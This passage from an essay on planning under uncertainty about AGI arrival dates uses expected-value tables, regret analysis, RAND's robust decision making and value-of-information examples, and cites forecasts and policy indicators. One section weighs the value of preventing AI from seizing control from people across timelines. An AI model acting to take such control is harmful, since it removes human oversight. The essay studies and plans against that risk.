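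Dividing arrival dates into "early" and "late" also hides most of the arrival distribution. If the line falls at the start of 2035, the grid separates arrival in 2034 from arrival in 2036 but groups 2036 with 2090. Kokotajlo's median in the spring of 2026 was 2030 and Ord's was 2038, so they would put most of the probability in opposite rows. The grid has no row for AGI never arriving, and most people would probably file that outcome under "late", even though the scenario there still ends with AGI transforming the labour market.

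The late row also combines different reasons for the delay. Governments might spend the extra years preparing if they had deliberately held AGI back, as in *AI 2040*, but lose interest if researchers had got stuck. A planner who wants to separate these cases needs a third axis, which doubles the grid to eight cells.

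## Decisions made before the date is known

A government that wants experienced AI inspectors by 2034 has to start training them years earlier, while AGI could still arrive in 2028 or 2045. The standard way to make such a choice is to compare expected values, which weight the arrival dates by their probabilities in the same way as the forecasts for 2040. Here V is how much an action would achieve if AGI arrived on date t:

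EV(action) = Σ P(T = t) × V(action, t)

Suppose a funder is choosing between a quick project, such as an emergency plan for containing a dangerous AI system, and a ten-year project, such as founding a research field. The figures in this example are invented. The quick project is ready by 2028 but gradually goes out of date. The ten-year project achieves nothing if AGI arrives before it is finished. If the funder splits the money, each project achieves 70% of what it would with full funding, because the most useful work is done first.

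| Units of benefit if AGI arrives in | 2028 | 2034 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Ten-year project | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Half the money on each | 7.0 | 4.2 | 15.4 |

The best choice depends on the funder's probabilities for the three dates.

| Probabilities of 2028, 2034 and 2045 | Quick project | Ten-year project | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (early) | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
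| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 (middle) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 (late) | 4.0 | 12.0 | 11.2 |

Splitting the money is the best choice under the middle forecast and within one unit of the best choice under the other two. A funder who planned only for the middle forecast's median date, 2034, would see no value in the ten-year project, although its expected value is as high as the quick project's.

The split does well only because half the money buys more than half the benefit. If it bought exactly half, splitting would never be the best choice, because its value would always be midway between those of funding either project alone. If each project needed most of its budget to work, and half the money bought only 30% of the benefit, splitting would be worth 3.6 on the middle forecast, compared with 6.0 for either project alone.

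### Hedging towards an early arrival

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns against two mistakes in handling uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. One is to plan for whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year cannot plan as if it won't erupt, even though experts think it might not. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until AGI is so close that only hasty responses are possible.

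Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. This is consistent with maximising expected value. If a given amount of work achieves more in an unprepared world, V is larger for early dates, so the formula already gives them more weight.

Ord also defends slow work, using the example of whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern. It would be worth more than a quick project if it would otherwise achieve more than 1.25 times as much. Under Kokotajlo's spring forecast, which has a median of 2030, the book would keep less than half of its value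 and would have to achieve more than twice as much.

Slow projects can clear even the higher bar if they keep growing. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

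One objection is that people who work on AI risk already concentrate on early dates. Ord agrees, and suspects that some are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though nobody has a full list of their work. A new funder should therefore ask what the next grant would add. Suppose others have already paid for half of the quick project. On the middle forecast, funding the other half adds 1.8 units, while funding the first half of the ten-year project adds 4.2. On the early forecast, the same grants add 2.4 and 1.4 units, so the quick project should still come first.

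Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate V for different dates. It compares how much good it would do to prevent AI from seizing control from people in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Its two estimators thought a future without such a takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a rushed transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. They also thought it would be worth 55–90% more in the 2035 world than in the 2045 world, where they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence.

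On those figures, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. According to the note, this is plausible for experienced researchers who can start at once, but less so for funders, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in so little time. For work on problems other than takeover, the note tentatively favours focusing on AGI arrival dates more than ten years away.

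The ranking of the dates could easily change. The two estimators' figures for the value of the future in the 2027 world differed by a factor of nearly five, and both say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The claim that money and expertise suit different dates is more secure, because it depends on how long each takes to use. The note deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, so anyone who accepts the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues should give early work more weight.

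Another objection is that effort spread across every possible date may be too thin to prepare well for any of them. This is a serious problem for individuals, who rarely get much from half a doctorate and half an emergency plan. A large funder or a government can avoid it by paying some people to work entirely on early arrival and others entirely on late arrival. Hedging is therefore mostly a task for whoever divides up the work, and a person with unusual skills can reasonably specialise in preparing for one date.

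*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends a similar division to AI developers. It considers AGI before 2030 plausible, and says developers should have an "anytime" approach ready, made up of safety measures they can apply whenever they need to. More basic research, which might take many years but could make AI much safer, would continue at the same time.

Unfinished work may also keep some value. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an incomplete research agenda to the first AIs capable of doing research, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to study. If the unfinished ten-year project were worth 5 units instead of nothing when AGI arrives in 2028 or 2034, its value on the early forecast would rise from 2.0 to 6.5. The argument applies better to written research than to a training programme,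 and it assumes that people could trust the AI with the work.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for such situations around 2000. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

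As in decision scaling, the analyst starts with a plan and looks for the conditions in which it fails. The difference is that the analyst uses a model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, and a computer search to find the conditions the failures have in common. The analyst then changes the plan to deal with those conditions and tests it again.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add subsidies for clean technology to a carbon tax. They simulated people and firms choosing between energy technologies in 1,611 futures, which differed in, for example, how quickly buyers learn from one another. For each future, they calculated a policy's regret, meaning how much worse it did than the best policy for that future. The tax with subsidies did better than the tax alone if buyers had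 varied preferences and either the new technologies became much cheaper as they spread or their users learned a lot from them. Finally, they searched for futures that would overturn the recommendation.

The same calculation for the funder's three options shows where each one fails.

| Regret if AGI arrives in | 2028 | 2034 | 2045 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
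| Ten-year project | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Half on each | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The quick project fails badly only if AGI is late, so an analyst would look for a cheap way to prepare for that case. The funder might pay for the first two years of the ten-year project and expand it in 2029 if AGI has not arrived. Plans that adapt to events often do better than fixed ones.

A funder who maximised expected value on the early forecast would choose the quick project and gain one unit over the split. If the late forecast were right, that choice would lose 7.2 units. Advocates of robust decision making consider it unwise to risk that loss for such a small gain based on one doubtful forecast.

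The main reply is that the method uses probabilities implicitly. Suppose the funder wants the plan whose regret is below 2 in the most futures. The quick project passes in two of the three futures, and each of the other options passes in one. If the analyst adds arrival in 2055 and 2065, with the same results as 2045, the ten-year project passes in three of the five futures and the quick project still passes in only two. As with equally weighted emissions scenarios, the implied probabilities depend on how the analyst divides up the future. Here, the implied probability of late arrival rises from a third to three fifths. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to avoid when the analyst counts futures.

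Some analysts instead prefer the plan that does well on most forecasts. But if the funder gives the early, middle and late forecasts equal weight, they average out to a probability of one third for each date, and the funder could simply have maximised expected value using those probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer, which is that if the evidence is too poor for any single forecast to be the correct one, the share of forecasts that favour a plan is not the probability that the plan is right. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because the method's advocates often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist.

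Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret avoids counting futures, but a single far-fetched future on the list can decide the result. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method is too new for any effect on long-term policy to be visible. It is most useful for showing how a plan fails and suggesting repairs, but whether a repair is worth making still depends on how likely the failure is.

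### Which policies depend on the date

A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too late could do much more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe, but if they prepare and it arrives in 2050, they will only have trained experts and built testing laboratories sooner than necessary. Sarma and colleagues reply that early preparation can also do harm that is harder to see. Strict rules can favour large companies over start-ups, and nobody can count the inventions that a rule discouraged. The argument could also justify almost any expense, since it rests on the chance of a catastrophe.

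They therefore look first for policies that are useful no matter when AGI arrives. These include hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their progress and setting up forums for international coordination. They also want continued support for research, infrastructure and talent regardless of the latest forecast, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

Other policies make sense only for some dates. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense only if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs only if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues time such policies according to the harm they address. Security measures should be based on what AI can demonstrably do, not on how widely people use it, and should be planned for the earlier plausible dates. Help for workers can be based on actual changes in employment and wages. But the laws, funds and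 training programmes behind that help take years to create, so a government that starts on them only after job losses will be too late.

Sarma and colleagues also propose that any plan assuming a late arrival be reconsidered if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or if more than half of AI research is automated.

By late 2026 the software trigger was close to being met. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found that public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours about half the time. A two-week project takes about 80 hours, which public models will reach in about six months if task length keeps doubling every four months. Unreleased models may have reached it already. But the trigger doesn't specify how reliable the AI must be. Naam also found that such measurements greatly overstate performance on real work, which would push the date back.

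The research trigger may already have been met, depending on what counts as research. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, so its share of research would probably exceed half if measured by code, but might not if measured by decisions about what to study. Research speed doesn't settle the question either. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. That is close to the estimated speed-up at Anthropic, but Tadepalli doubts that AI's help is the main cause.

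RAND's wider list of indicators has also aged unevenly since early 2026.

| Indicator | Early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | Well below expert level | 94% by September |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Large reported gains, with people directing strategy | Progress at Anthropic estimated at about twice its historical rate |
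| Effects on the whole economy | Not yet visible in statistics | Still no large effect on GDP or employment |

A government that followed this advice would review its security policies now, while continuing to watch the labour market and prepare its response.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using the indicators to trigger a fixed policy. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance, and then disagree about whether AI has crossed it. These are good reasons not to fix the response in advance, but a trigger that commits nobody to anything is easy to ignore. A government could instead name the organisation that will measure the indicators and promise a review within a month of a given result.

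### What a better forecast is worth

The value of information is how much a decision-maker's expected result improves if she can learn something before choosing. On the middle forecast, the funder's best option without more information is to split the money, for an expected 8.4 units. If she could first learn the exact date, she would choose the quick project for 2028 or 2034 and the ten-year project for 2045. Her expected result would then be 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 11.4 units, so knowing the date is worth 3.0 units.

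Partial information is worth less. If she could learn only whether AGI will arrive in 2028, she would choose the quick project if the answer was yes and split the money otherwise. Her expected result would be 9.3, and the information would be worth 0.9.

A better forecast has no value if it leads to the same choice. If new evidence raised the probability that AGI arrives in 2028 from 30% to 35% and lowered the probability for 2045 to 25%, splitting the money would still be best, at 8.0 units compared with 6.4 for the quick project. A better forecast also doesn't help if the policy is worth adopting for every plausible date, such as hiring technical experts, or if the forecast comes after the money is spent. Sarma and colleagues still think forecasting is worth funding, because governments can use the same measurements to tell when to revise the policies that do depend on the date.

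For some decisions, learning what AGI would do is worth more than learning when it will arrive. In an invented example, a government can spend 12 units on a fund for displaced workers. Without the fund, it will lose 20 units if AGI arrives before 2040 and causes severe job losses. AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by then, and a 50% chance of causing severe job losses if it does. The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.5 × 20, or 7 units, which is less than the 12 units the fund requires, so the government does not create it.

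If the government learned that AGI would arrive before 2040, the expected loss would rise to 10, still less than the cost of the fund. If it learned that AGI would arrive later, it would have even less reason to build the fund. A perfect forecast of whether AGI will arrive before 2040 would therefore be worth nothing, because it would not change the government's decision. If the government instead learned that job losses would be severe once AGI arrived, the expected loss would be 14 and it would build the fund. Research that settled how severe the losses would be would lower the expected cost from 7 to 6, so it would be worth 1 unit. Settling both questions would be worth 2.8 units, because the government would then pay for the fund only when it was needed.

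In the survey by Karger and colleagues, AI progress accounted for only about 5% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts, which suggests that research on effects deserves more attention. But the share of variance doesn't measure how much knowing AGI's arrival date would improve decisions. An early arrival might be so unlikely that it adds little to the variance, and still be the only case in which a security agency would act differently.

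Research on effects also has to succeed to be useful, so a study with only a one in ten chance of settling whether job losses would be severe would be worth 0.1 units to the government. The studies most worth funding are therefore those that could give an answer before the government has to choose, such as studies of how quickly displaced workers find new jobs or how long firms take to adopt each new model.
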